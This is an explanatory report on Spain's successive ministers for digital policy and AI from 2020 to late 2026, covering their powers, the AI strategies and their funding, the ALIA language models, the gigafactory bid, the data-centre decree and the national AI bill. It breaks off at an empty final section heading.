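# Spain's ministers for digital policy and AI: Nadia Calviño, José Luis Escrivá and Óscar López

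## The three ministers and the powers of their office

Since January 2020 three people have held the Spanish cabinet post that covers artificial intelligence: Nadia Calviño, José Luis Escrivá and Óscar López. All three served under Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist prime minister. The ministry's name and its other duties have changed under each minister, but the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA) has handled AI throughout. The minister takes AI laws and strategies to the cabinet and is accountable for the public money spent on them, while SEDIA prepares them and does the daily work. A separate agency in A Coruña, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), checks whether AI systems comply with the law.

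Sánchez's government lost the general election of 29 November 2026. In early December it remains in office as a caretaker, and López is still at the ministry. It is not yet clear whether the ministry will continue after he leaves.

### From the economy ministry to a ministry of its own

Calviño is an economist who spent twelve years at the European Commission and finished there as director-general for the budget. Sánchez made her economy minister in June 2018. Her ministry already had a state secretariat for digital affairs, but its title did not include "digital" until Sánchez reorganised the government in January 2020. Calviño signed *Real Decreto 101/2020* (2020) as third vice-president and minister of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation. The decree is dated 17 January and appears in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE). She later became first vice-president.

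The joint ministry lasted until November 2023, when Sánchez abolished it through the BOE's *Real Decreto 829/2023* (2023), leaving Calviño with the economy and giving digital policy to Escrivá. The BOE (2023) of 29 December records Calviño's departure as first vice-president and minister, and at the start of January she became president of the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender.

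Escrivá is also an economist. According to the World Economic Forum's *José Luis Escrivá*, he started at the Bank of Spain, became the first president of the country's independent fiscal watchdog, AIReF, in 2014, and ran the ministry for social security and migration from January 2020. On 29 December 2023 Sánchez dismissed him as digital minister and reappointed him the same day. This was a formality, needed because the ministry had just taken over responsibility for the civil service from the finance ministry and had to be renamed.

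Three consecutive decrees of 5 September 2024 made the next change. The BOE's *Real Decreto 889/2024* (2024) ended Escrivá's term, the BOE's *Real Decreto 890/2024* (2024) appointed López, and the BOE's *Real Decreto 891/2024* (2024) made Escrivá governor of the Bank of Spain. (The World Economic Forum profile has him leaving the ministry in August, which the decrees contradict.)

López is a party politician who did not come from economics or technology. According to Newsbook (2024), he led the Socialists in Castile and León from 2008 to 2012, served as the national party's organisation secretary until 2014, became its spokesman in the Senate in 2015, and became head of the state hotel chain Paradores in 2018. He was Sánchez's chief of staff from July 2021 and automatically left that post when he became minister.

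| Period | Minister | Name of the ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2020 to November 2023 | Nadia Calviño | Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation |
| November 2023 to 29 December 2023 | José Luis Escrivá | Digital Transformation |
| 29 December 2023 to 5 September 2024 | José Luis Escrivá | Digital Transformation and the Civil Service |
| Since 5 September 2024 (caretaker since the election of 29 November 2026) | Óscar López | Digital Transformation and the Civil Service |

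The split gave AI policy a minister who did not also have to run the economy, but who had somewhat less influence in the cabinet. Calviño was a vice-president and chaired the cabinet's committee on economic affairs, so she could settle much of digital policy within her own department. Escrivá and López, neither of whom has been a vice-president, have had to work with another minister on economic policy and reforms to improve competitiveness, which the 2023 decree left with the economy ministry.

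Spain had a purely digital ministry for less than six weeks before the ministry also took on responsibility for the civil service. Since then, the minister who promotes AI has also been in charge of public administration, a large potential user of it.

### What the minister, SEDIA and AESIA each do

Article 22 of the 2023 decree, in the BOE's consolidated text, makes the ministry responsible for the "proposal and execution" of government policy on telecommunications, the information society, digital transformation and the development and promotion of AI. A second paragraph adds public administration and the civil service. The minister oversees three state secretariats: one for telecommunications and digital infrastructure, one for the civil service, and SEDIA.

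A minister can sign ministerial orders and open calls for grants within the department's budget, but can only propose national strategies, decrees, bills and senior appointments. These need the approval of the whole cabinet, the Council of Ministers. For example, López proposed María González Veracruz as the new head of SEDIA, the cabinet deliberated, and the king signed the BOE's *Real Decreto 984/2024* (2024) on 24 September 2024.

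Other ministries share responsibility for AI policy. Under the same 2023 decree, the finance ministry controls budgets and spending, the science ministry handles research and technological development "in all sectors", and the ministry of the presidency manages the legislative programme. A digital minister who wants to build a supercomputer or pass a law therefore needs several colleagues to agree.

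SEDIA turns the minister's priorities into programmes. It drafts the AI strategies, designs and manages the funding, and prepares Spain's positions on EU digital law. Its head ranks just below the minister and often knows the subject better. Carme Artigas held the job under Calviño, and María Teresa Ledo for most of Escrivá's term. López replaced Ledo with González Veracruz within three weeks of taking office (ESMARTCITY, 2024). Two months later the cabinet reorganised SEDIA and added a directorate-general for digital services and audiovisual media, so its work also covers online platforms and broadcasting (ESMARTCITY, 2024).

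AESIA can ask a company for documentation, inspect an AI system and open proceedings that may end in a fine. It also publishes guidance and advises organisations on compliance. It has its own legal personality and staff, but it belongs to the ministry through SEDIA, whose head chairs its governing council. The people who promote Spanish AI therefore help run the body that polices it. EU law requires national AI authorities to act independently and impartially. An agency inside a ministry can meet that standard, but its independence depends more on the minister's good behaviour than a free-standing regulator's would.

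Most of the law that AESIA supervises is European. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans some practices, such as social scoring and techniques that manipulate people into harmful decisions. "High-risk" systems include AI for sorting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or marking students, and AI that serves as a safety component in products like medical devices. Companies may sell these systems if they manage the risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A third group is subject only to transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone publishing a deepfake must disclose it. Other systems, such as spam filters, face almost no new obligations. The European Commission enforces a separate set of rules for general-purpose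 models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, with extra duties for the most powerful ones. AESIA deals mainly with systems in use in Spain, and the Spanish minister has little direct say over the companies that train the largest models.

### How a government bill becomes law

The AI Act applies in Spain without being copied into Spanish law, but it leaves each member state to name its supervisors and set the detailed rules on penalties through national legislation.

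A Spanish government bill starts as an *anteproyecto*, a draft that the responsible ministry writes and takes to the cabinet for a first reading. After public consultation and reports from advisory bodies such as the Council of State, the ministry revises the text and brings it back. Once the cabinet approves it a second time, it becomes a *proyecto de ley*, a bill, and goes to Congress, the lower house. Announcements often blur this difference. A minister who presents an "AI law" after the first reading is presenting a draft that parliament has not received and that may still change a good deal.

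In Congress, the parties can try to reject the bill as a whole or amend it article by article, first in committee and then, usually, in the full chamber. The Senate can propose changes or veto the text, but Congress makes the final decision. An ordinary law needs more votes in favour than against. An organic law, the type the Constitution requires for developing fundamental rights, needs an absolute majority of Congress (176 of 350 members) in a final vote on the whole text. The government chose the organic form for its AI bill, which it sent to Congress in 2026.

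When parliament dissolves for an election, nearly all its unfinished business lapses, including bills that have spent months in committee. The new government must start again with its own bill, although it can reuse the old text.

### The election of November 2026 and the caretaker government

Sánchez called the election early. With 98.99 percent of the vote counted, the right-wing parties had 184 seats, eight more than a majority, and the Socialists had 116, according to People's Daily Online's *Spain's right-wing parties win parliamentary majority as vote counting nears completion* (2026). The centre-right People's Party (PP) came first. Its leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, will need the 52 members of the hard-right party Vox to govern, as Vergara Pedreira pointed out in *Feijóo gana las elecciones y tendrá que gobernar España* (2026). If the right-wing parties agree, they can pass an organic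 law on AI without votes from the left.

Sánchez resigned as Socialist leader but remains acting prime minister, as RTVE's *¿Qué competencias tiene el Gobierno en funciones?* (2026) explains. The Constitution keeps an outgoing government in office until the new one takes over. The Government Act limits it to handling ordinary public business, except in proven cases of urgency or for reasons of general interest that it expressly justifies. The Act also bars a caretaker government from sending bills to parliament or approving a budget bill. So López can keep the ministry's existing programmes going, but he cannot send Congress a new AI bill.

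There is some dispute about when the limits began. Pardillo (2026), in *Qué puede hacer Sánchez hasta las elecciones del 29N*, gives the standard answer that a government becomes a caretaker only after the election. In El Imparcial's *Gobierno en funciones*, José Luis Martínez López-Muñiz argues that the restrictions should apply from the dissolution of parliament, because a government that depends on Congress loses its mandate for new political choices when Congress is dissolved. He objects in particular to costly measures in the weeks before a vote. His argument about how governments ought to behave is reasonable, but he concedes that the statute applies only from the election, so the ministry legally kept its full executive powers until 29 November.

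The PP wants more restraint than the statute requires. On 5 December, Qué!'s *Traspaso de poderes* (2026) reported the party's call for neutrality, no spending and no appointments before the new prime minister's investiture, and the government's promise of an exemplary handover. The party cannot mean "no spending" literally, since a ministry has to pay its staff and honour grants already awarded. But the ministry would have to show why a large new programme could not wait until after the investiture.

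The new Congress and Senate meet for the first time on 23 December 2026, according to *Qué pasa después de las elecciones del 29N* (Pastor, 2026). The king then consults the parties and proposes a candidate for prime minister. The candidate needs an absolute majority in a first vote or, 48 hours later, more votes for than against. The date of the handover therefore depends on how quickly the PP and Vox reach an agreement.

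The winner of that election can decide the ministry's future almost immediately, because Spanish prime ministers create, change and abolish ministries and state secretariats by royal decree, without a vote in parliament. Sánchez split Calviño's department this way in 2023. El Español's *La élite europea en política digital* (2026) raised the question of the ministry's future two weeks before the election and noted that only six of Europe's sixteen most influential countries have a digital ministry. That count is weak evidence for or against keeping the ministry. Spain ran AI policy from the economy ministry for almost four years, and its first national AI strategy dates from that period.

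Abolition would also be less disruptive than it sounds. In 2023 the existing units kept working until new rules on each ministry's structure took effect, and public agencies moved to whichever ministry took over their field. If the next prime minister follows that model, SEDIA's staff and AESIA would probably move to another ministry and keep working. EU law would still require Spain to have a national AI supervisor.

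### López's other jobs

López is still in post. On 1 December, Europa Press's *Óscar López apuesta por primarias rápidas en PSOE* (2026) described him as acting minister and general secretary of the Madrid Socialists. He is also the party's candidate for president of the Madrid region in 2027 and will face the PP incumbent, Isabel Díaz Ayuso.

He had held all three roles at once for some time before the election, which drew questions. In September 2026 he told interviewers that he would combine the ministry with the candidacy for as long as Sánchez saw fit (Europa Press, *Óscar López dice que compatibilizará el Ministerio con la candidatura a Madrid*, 2026). He defended the arrangement by comparing himself with Ayuso (González-Madiedo, *Óscar López justifica en TVE su triple cargo comparándose con Ayuso*, 2026). The comparison is imperfect because Ayuso combines her party post with the regional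 office she is defending, whereas López was running a national ministry while campaigning for a different job.

On 7 October López withdrew from the Socialist list for Congress, saying that he would campaign for Sánchez and then focus on Madrid (Barrionuevo, 2026, *Óscar López se baja de la lista del PSOE al Congreso*). The day after the election, his party announced that he would concentrate "100%" on Madrid to prepare for the regional election in May (Europa Press, 2026, *PSOE-M destaca que mantienen escaños*). He remains legally responsible for Spain's AI policy until his successor takes office, after which he will have neither a ministry nor a seat in Congress from which to defend his record on it.

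## Strategies, language models and computing: where the money went

Most of the public money that the three ministers put into AI came from NextGenerationEU, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The EU paid Spain in instalments, each tied to agreed milestones, and Spain had until 31 August 2026 to meet them. All three ministers therefore had a strong reason to commit money quickly.

Some of the sums they announced include private investment that the government only hoped to attract, and others are purchases of shares, which the state might one day sell. Grant money also has to pass through a call for applications, an award and a payment, which can take years. Spanish budget statistics treat recovery money as spent once a ministry transfers it to another public body, even if no company or university has received any of it. AIReF, the fiscal watchdog that Escrivá once ran, has complained repeatedly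 that the government publishes too little about what happens to the money after that. It is much harder to find out how much money reached anyone than what each minister announced.

| Programme | Sum announced | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 AI strategy (Calviño) | €600 million for 2021 to 2023 | Period over |
| MareNostrum 5 supercomputer | About €151 million, shared with the EU and other countries | Running since December 2023 |
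| 2024 AI strategy (Escrivá) | €1.5 billion for 2024 and 2025 | Period over; ALIA models released |
| AI adoption in companies (López) | €180 million | Announced in August 2026 |
| AI gigafactory (López) | €719 million in shares, €300 million to the EU's supercomputing body | Not built; bids due by 4 February 2027 |

### Calviño and the 2020 AI strategy

Sánchez presented the 2020 AI strategy that December, with Calviño as the minister responsible. It had a budget of €600 million over three years and six lines of action: research, skills, data and computing infrastructure, AI in companies, AI in public administration, and ethics and regulation. The recovery plan that Spain agreed with Brussels in 2021 had a separate chapter for the strategy, worth €500 million, so the EU was paying for most of it.

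SEDIA distributed much of this money through competitive grants. One early call offered €50 million to groups of companies and research centres working on AI for farming, health, the energy transition and similar areas. Other calls supported university chairs in AI and projects to bring AI into particular industries. This is a normal way to fund research, but it meant Calviño had no single product to present as the result.

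Digital Spain 2025, the wider agenda around the strategy, had a far larger headline figure. When the government launched it in July 2020, it announced €70 billion by the end of 2022. It expected private companies to invest about €50 billion of that, and hoped to get roughly €15 billion of the remaining €20 billion from the EU. Much of the public part had little to do with AI. Kit Digital, a scheme of about €3 billion, mostly helped small firms buy websites, online shops and invoicing software.

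The agenda also aimed to have a quarter of Spanish companies using AI or big data by 2025. Spain's statistics institute found that about a fifth of companies with ten or more employees were using AI early that year, up sharply from 2024, though the two measures do not match exactly. The jump came after ChatGPT and its rivals had made AI cheap and easy to try, so Calviño's grants probably contributed little to the increase.

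### Escrivá, MareNostrum 5 and the 2024 AI strategy

Escrivá put more emphasis on things that the state would build itself. The cabinet approved a new AI strategy in May 2024, with €1.5 billion for two years on top of the €600 million from the earlier one. Most of the money again came from the recovery plan. One part covered the computing power, data storage, language models and trained people that AI developers need. Another promoted the use of AI in companies and public bodies, and a third dealt with transparency and oversight, including the work of AESIA. Escrivá left less than four months after the cabinet approved the strategy, so López had to spend nearly all the money.

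Work on the computing part began before Escrivá's strategy. In 2019 EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, chose Barcelona as the site for MareNostrum 5, and it ordered the machine while Calviño was in office. MareNostrum 5 opened at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) in December 2023, a month after Escrivá became digital minister. It cost about €151 million, half from EuroHPC and half from Spain, Portugal and Turkey. The part best suited to AI has 4,480 Nvidia H100 processors, which many companies were then using to train large models. Escrivá's strategy set aside another €90 million to expand MareNostrum 5.

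Barcelona now also hosts an "AI factory", where EuroHPC gives companies and researchers access to computing and help with using it. Spain has a second one at the Galician Supercomputing Center, according to Diari Catalunya's *Spain commits 300 million to European AI for gigafactory bid*. MareNostrum 5 is the clearest example of Spanish AI spending that produced a working system, although neither Calviño nor Escrivá can take sole credit for it.

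### ALIA, the public language models

Sánchez announced in February 2024 that Spain would build its own language model, and Escrivá's strategy made ALIA one of its main projects. Commercial models learn mostly from English text. The government wanted models that handled Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician well and that public bodies could run without depending on a foreign supplier. BSC leads the work, and university teams in the Basque Country, Galicia, Alicante and Jaén contribute text and expertise in their languages.

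Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text in small pieces called tokens. After each batch they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token more accurately. BSC pre-trained its model from scratch on MareNostrum 5, with text in 35 European languages and computer code. There is far more English online than Basque or Galician, so the team doubled the weight of Spain's languages and halved that of English and code. This produces a "base" model, which continues whatever text it is given. In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of requests and good answers so that it can work as an assistant.

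BSC released two small models in 2024 under the name Salamandra, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. ALIA-40B, with 40 billion, followed in January 2025, after López had taken over. Anyone can download the models and use them commercially. BSC first released ALIA-40B only as a base model, which was of little use as a chatbot, and published an instruction-tuned version later.

On general tests of knowledge and reasoning, ALIA-40B trailed the best open models of similar size from American and Chinese companies, which had much more computing power for training. Spain could arguably have got more for its money by adapting one of those models. Researchers at the University of the Basque Country took this approach with Latxa, training Meta's Llama models further on Basque text. Latxa beat earlier open models on Basque tests by a wide margin. But anyone who adapts a foreign model has to accept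 its licence and usually cannot find out what its original training data contained. Whether avoiding those limits justifies the cost of training a model from scratch depends on how much public bodies end up using ALIA.

The government announced two pilot projects along with ALIA-40B: an internal chatbot for the tax agency and a tool to help family doctors detect heart failure earlier. López, who was also in charge of the civil service, was well placed to expand this work. Both pilots were sensible first projects, but they were small relative to the Spanish administration and needed further work to become services that officials use every day.

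### Company grants, chips and the complaints about delivery

On the last day for meeting recovery milestones, López announced €180 million to speed up the use of AI in companies (Europa Press, *El Gobierno reparte 180 millones para acelerar la implantación de la IA*, 2026). He was in Santander that day for the annual meeting of Ametic, the digital industry's trade association.

The industry wanted more than another announcement. El Español's *A Óscar López le "sobra ambición digital"* (2026) described companies begging for a hearing and a government with no answer for its failures. The government was avoiding Sánchez's earlier promise of a chip factory and had not explained exactly how it was using European funds. López replied that there was digital ambition to spare, which does not really answer a complaint about delivery. A list of what the ministry had paid, to whom and for what would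 have answered it.

In March 2024, while Escrivá was minister, the national and Andalusian governments agreed with Imec, a Belgian microelectronics institute, to plan a chip research centre in Málaga. Such a centre develops and tests new ways of making chips on a small production line but does not manufacture them in volume, so even if completed, it would not have been the factory that Sánchez had promised.

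More than two years later, the government was still arranging money for Imec's work in Spain. BOE's *Real Decreto 469/2026, de 10 de junio* (2026) provides for a direct grant, without a competition, from the recovery fund to the Fundación IMEC Spain for a microelectronics research and development project. The cabinet approved the decree less than three months before the fund's deadline, which suggests that at least some of the industry's impatience was fair.

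### The gigafactory bid

By then López was giving much of his attention to a bigger project, an AI gigafactory, which is the EU's term for a very large data centre for training and running AI models. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each one to have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful AI factories have now. Holland High Tech, a Dutch technology network, puts the minimum at 100,000 processors for each of three large sites and 75,000 for each of four medium-sized ones. Even a medium-sized site would have more than sixteen times as many as MareNostrum 5.

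EuroHPC and the participating countries will jointly buy computing time from the winning consortia rather than simply giving them a construction grant, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Each winner gets a large public customer, but it still has to raise the money for construction and find buyers for the rest of its capacity.

On 16 June 2026 Spain's cabinet authorised SETT, a state technology company under López's ministry, to invest €719 million in the Spanish consortium (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *El Gobierno aprueba una inversión de 719 millones de euros*, 2026). A week later the cabinet approved a €300 million contribution to EuroHPC, which López described as a requirement for bidding (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026).

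The cabinet may have acted before the EU opened the competition partly because of the recovery deadline. While negotiating new rules for EuroHPC, governments had clarified how countries could put leftover recovery money into gigafactories and still meet the August deadline, according to the Council of the EU (2025).

García Couce (2026), in *El Gobierno confía en que España acoja una de las tres primeras*, lists the consortium's shareholders. Banco Santander, the construction group ACS and Telefónica have 15.67 percent each, and Multiverse Computing, a Spanish AI company, has 4 percent. SETT has 47.99 percent and the Catalan government 1 percent. If all shareholders pay the same price per share, SETT's €719 million implies total capital of about €1.5 billion, including about €235 million from each of the three large companies. But the project is supposed to involve about €5 billion, so the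 other €3.5 billion would have to come from loans, further fundraising or sales of computing time. Taxpayers would supply almost half of the initial capital, but the private shareholders would have control with 51 percent.

López sounded certain when he told the Santander meeting that Spain was going to host one of the EU's first three gigafactories. Antonio Garamendi, the head of the employers' confederation CEOE, said he hoped so, but he liked things once they were done.

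Garamendi's caution has proved better founded. In September, Spain had reserved less money for the project's second phase than any other country in Lot 1, its part of the competition, according to Economía Digital's *Así va la carrera europea por la gigafactoría de IA* (2026). Two weeks later, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the bid as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. Portugal backs the Spanish project, and the two countries had pledged €200 million for the first phase, while Spain had pledged another €50 million for the second. But Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported that they still had no agreement on 21 October.

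Other countries were late too. The EU originally asked for bids by 12 November. It moved the date to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November EuroHPC JU gave Lot 1 bidders until 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. It also told bidders to enter their tenders again, because it would disregard everything already in the system.

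In early December 2026 the outcome for Spain is still undecided, and a new government may be in office when the bidding closes. Any extra money that needs a new budget will have to wait for that government. The PP would have some reason to continue, because one of the project's two sites, San Fernando de Henares, is in the Madrid region, which the party governs. The other site is Móra la Nova in Catalonia, where work has gone on regardless of the election. In November the Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land there, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026).

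Environmental groups and the CGT trade union have formed a coalition to stop the AI gigafactory in Móra la Nova because of the water and electricity it would use. It would use as much electricity as 180,000 homes, according to Alexandre (2026) in *La gigafactoria d’IA de Móra la Nova consumirà l’electricitat de 180.000 llars*. If a home uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, this is a constant load of roughly 70 megawatts (MW).

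Ramon López de Mántaras, who founded the AI institute of Spain's national research council, doubts that gigafactories are viable. In the interview *Ramon López de Mántaras, experto en Inteligencia Artificial* (Castaño, 2026), he said that a gigafactory is much more like a petrochemical plant than a car factory. The comparison is a useful warning to towns hoping for jobs, since data centres employ few people for what they cost. The ministry's case for the project rests more on giving Spain and Europe their own computing capacity than on jobs.

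### The data-centre decree

Electricity is also the main subject of the last big measure of López's term. Sara Aagesen, the minister for ecological transition, said in November that data centres with 15 gigawatts (GW) of demand already had permits and another 20 GW was waiting, according to Público's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026). Spain's peak demand is around 40 GW. Developers often reserve grid capacity they never use, so the real increase will be much smaller, but even a third of that capacity would put heavy pressure on the system.

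The government published a draft decree in August. It would have required new data centres of 1 MW or more to get at least 80 percent of their electricity from additional renewable sources, matched hour by hour, as pv magazine's *Spain to require data centers to source 80% of electricity from renewables* (2026) reported. "Additional" meant capacity installed within the previous 18 months, and existing data centres were exempt, according to pv Europe. Hourly matching is the expensive part, because a company needs wind power, batteries or some other supply after dark. Annual matching would let it buy surplus solar power at midday and count that against what it uses at night.

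López's ministry was one of several behind the draft decree, and he handled digital sovereignty. Companies subject to EU law would have to operate the data centres and control the associated data (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). López ruled out a moratorium on new data centres. In October he called Spain a pioneer in regulating both AI and data centres, and the government said it expected to pass the decree before the election (Europa Press, *El Gobierno espera aprobar "en breve" y antes del 29N*, 2026).

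It did so with nine days to spare. The cabinet approved the decree on 20 November, and it took effect two days later, according to Qué!'s *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026). The hour-by-hour rule now applies above 10 MW, which exempts many smaller sites. The government kept the 80 percent requirement despite opposition from much of the industry. It also clashed with the Council of State on more than ten points, according to El Español's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026).

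The government expects the decree to prevent a €5 billion rise in electricity bills, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026). The government's reasoning is that new data centres push up prices unless new supply arrives with them. Against this, Economía Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026) put the investment at risk at €67 billion. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because each depends on how many of the planned centres would have opened.

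The companies' own figures are smaller and more specific. The property company Merlin calculated that the decree would add €863 million to the cost of its data-centre plans, and Quetta, another developer, threatened to move €320 million of investment to Portugal, according to Economía Digital's *Los centros de datos, en vilo ante el Consejo de Ministros* (2026). A company can threaten to leave on the morning of a cabinet vote without having to follow through, but Merlin's estimate is harder to dismiss because hourly matching does cost money.

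Spain DC, the data-centre trade association, calls the decree a de facto ban and is taking it to court. The regional governments of Madrid and Aragón have announced challenges too, according to Qué!'s *Real decreto de centros de datos* (2026). They may not need to win, because the next cabinet can amend or repeal a royal decree by issuing another, without a vote in parliament. If that cabinet leaves the decree in place, the gigafactory will probably have to comply as well, since at 70 MW it would be far above the threshold.

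## From voluntary charter to binding law: the rules each minister pursued

A Spanish cabinet can pass a measure like the data-centre decree without parliament, but only a statute can define an offence and set the penalty. Calviño produced a charter and two decrees on AI, and AESIA opened under Escrivá. López wrote the bill that would have let the agency fine companies under the AI Act, but parliament dissolved before passing it.

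### The Digital Rights Charter

Calviño's ministry started with a non-binding text, the Digital Rights Charter. SEDIA asked a group of experts for a draft and put it out for public comment, and Sánchez presented the charter in July 2021. It covers subjects from privacy to children's safety online. Under its section on AI, people should be able to ask for human review of automated decisions that affect them and to challenge those decisions, and developers should prevent discrimination and make their systems open to audit.

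The charter was mainly a guide for later legislation and added no enforceable rights. Someone whose loan application was rejected by an algorithm, for example, could not sue the bank under it, although EU data protection law already gave that person a narrower right to human review. In the preamble to the AI bill, published as Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), the government credits the charter with putting Spain at the forefront of digital rights and serving as a model abroad. This is weak evidence for either claim because the government is praising its own charter.

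Two months later, a binding labour law, Law 12/2021, gave workers' representatives the right to know the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. The labour ministry had negotiated the law with unions and employers.

### The sandbox and AESIA's statute

In June 2022, in Brussels, the Spanish government and the European Commission announced a regulatory sandbox for the AI Act. The Commission had proposed the Act 14 months earlier, and lawmakers were still rewriting it. Companies would try out the Act's planned requirements on real systems, and Spain would use their experience to write guidance for everyone else. The cabinet approved the terms in Royal Decree 817/2023 on 8 November 2023, less than two weeks before Calviño lost responsibility for digital policy.

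To take part, a company answered a public call with a description of its AI system. If SEDIA selected it, the company applied the requirements with help from advisers. It had to identify the risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs and make sure a person could intervene. It then assessed its own compliance, showed SEDIA the evidence and planned how to monitor the system in use. At the end it received a report on its results. The company remained liable for any harm the system caused and still had to obey data protection law.

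The call did not open until December 2024, when López was minister. It offered up to 12 high-risk systems a year in the sandbox, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley* (2025). SEDIA filled the 12 places in spring 2025, and that December AESIA published 16 guides based on the trial. The guides are probably more useful than the trial, because any company can use them. The ministry called the experience satisfactory in *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), but 12 systems are a small sample, and companies that volunteer for a compliance exercise are likely to be better prepared than most.

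The other decree from Calviño's last months gave AESIA its founding statute, which BOE (2023) published on 2 September 2023. Parliament had already authorised the agency, and A Coruña's city council handed over property for its headquarters. The statute provides for cooperation with the defence ministry. Spain was between governments after the July 2023 election, so a caretaker cabinet approved this decree and the sandbox decree.

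### The AI Act deal and AESIA's first year

Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2023, so its officials negotiated the AI Act with the European Parliament on behalf of all 27 national governments. Carme Artigas, Calviño's state secretary at SEDIA, led the Council's side. *La propuesta de «Ley de Inteligencia Artificial» europea* (Presno Linera, 2023) records that the legislative process was still open on 20 November. Sánchez moved digital policy from Calviño to Escrivá that day.

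Artigas stayed on to finish the negotiations. Two disputes were especially difficult. France, Germany and Italy wanted companies that build general-purpose models to regulate themselves, while Parliament wanted binding duties. Parliament also wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, but governments wanted exceptions for the police. Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, after three days of talks. It included binding duties for general-purpose models and a ban on live facial recognition with exceptions for serious crimes.

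Artigas deserves more of the credit than either minister. Calviño was in charge for most of the presidency, and Escrivá had been in office for less than three weeks. But Artigas spoke for governments that disagreed, so she could not simply pursue Spain's preferences. She left SEDIA at the end of the month. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

AESIA began work in A Coruña in 2024, under Escrivá, with Ignasi Belda as its first director. At first it recruited staff and prepared, since the first bans did not apply until February 2025. *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (La Moncloa, 2026) advertises Spain as the first European country with an AI supervisory agency.

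SEDIA's head sat on AESIA's governing council. So did Ruiz de Toledo Rodríguez, who ran the AESIA project while serving as SEDIA's deputy director-general for grants, according to *Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial*, by Artero Muñoz, Ruiz de Toledo Rodríguez and Mairal Medina.

### López's bill

The cabinet gave the draft AI law its first reading on 11 March 2025 and declared it urgent. The public had until 26 March to comment, according to esmartcity.es (2025). The cabinet approved the bill more than 14 months after the first reading, on 26 May 2026. On 8 June Congress's governing bureau sent it to the committee on the economy, trade and digital transformation, and the official bulletin published it on 12 June. Members had until 30 June to propose amendments.

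López's ministry chose to spread supervision across existing authorities, reasoning that a bank supervisor understands credit scoring and a medical regulator understands medical devices. AESIA would have handled most of the rest.

| Supervisor | Main responsibilities under the bill |
| --- | --- |
| AESIA | Bans on harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, and reading emotions at work or school; high-risk AI in education, employment, critical infrastructure and most essential services; chatbots and deepfakes; anything not assigned elsewhere |
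| Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) and its regional counterparts | Bans on scraping faces for databases and on using biometrics to infer traits such as religion; most other biometric identification; migration and border control |
| General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) | Bans on predicting crime from personal profiles and on most live facial recognition by police; high-risk AI in courts and policing |
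| Bank of Spain | Credit scoring by the institutions it supervises |
| CNMV, the securities supervisor | Credit scoring by the firms it supervises |
| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Existing product regulators | AI in products such as toys, machinery and medical devices |

Escrivá would have returned to AI policy by this route, as governor of the Bank of Spain. The oddest choice of supervisor is the CGPJ, the judges' governing body, which has little experience of inspecting police software. The government chose it because the AI Act requires supervisors in this area to have special guarantees of independence. AESIA could have provided technical help, and would have taken over from any product regulator that reported a lack of money, staff or equipment.

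The maximum fine for a banned practice was €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. Failing to report a serious incident, such as a death, carried a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent. Most other breaches, including missing labels and inadequate human oversight, carried up to €7.5 million or 1 percent, and minor ones up to €500,000 or 0.5 percent. Small and medium-sized companies faced the lower of the two figures. A company that admitted the breach and paid early could halve its fine.

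The €7.5 million tier is surprisingly lenient, because the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover for many of the same breaches. La Moncloa's slides applied the higher figure to high-risk systems in general, but Article 30 of the bill applied it only to unreported incidents.

The bill's labelling provisions mainly attached penalties to duties already in the AI Act. Besides requiring disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, the Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it. Professional users must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These rules do not cover a private individual who posts a fake video for fun.

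The bill also went beyond the AI Act by requiring state bodies to list the AI systems they use in electronic administrative procedures, even those that are not high-risk. Each body would have appointed an AI delegate, a permanent employee who knew the technology and the law, to advise on purchases and check for discrimination. The delegate would also have promoted new AI projects, which is awkward to combine with checking them. A later government could probably introduce both measures by decree, since they concern the state's own organisation and carry no fines.

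### What changed and what critics objected to

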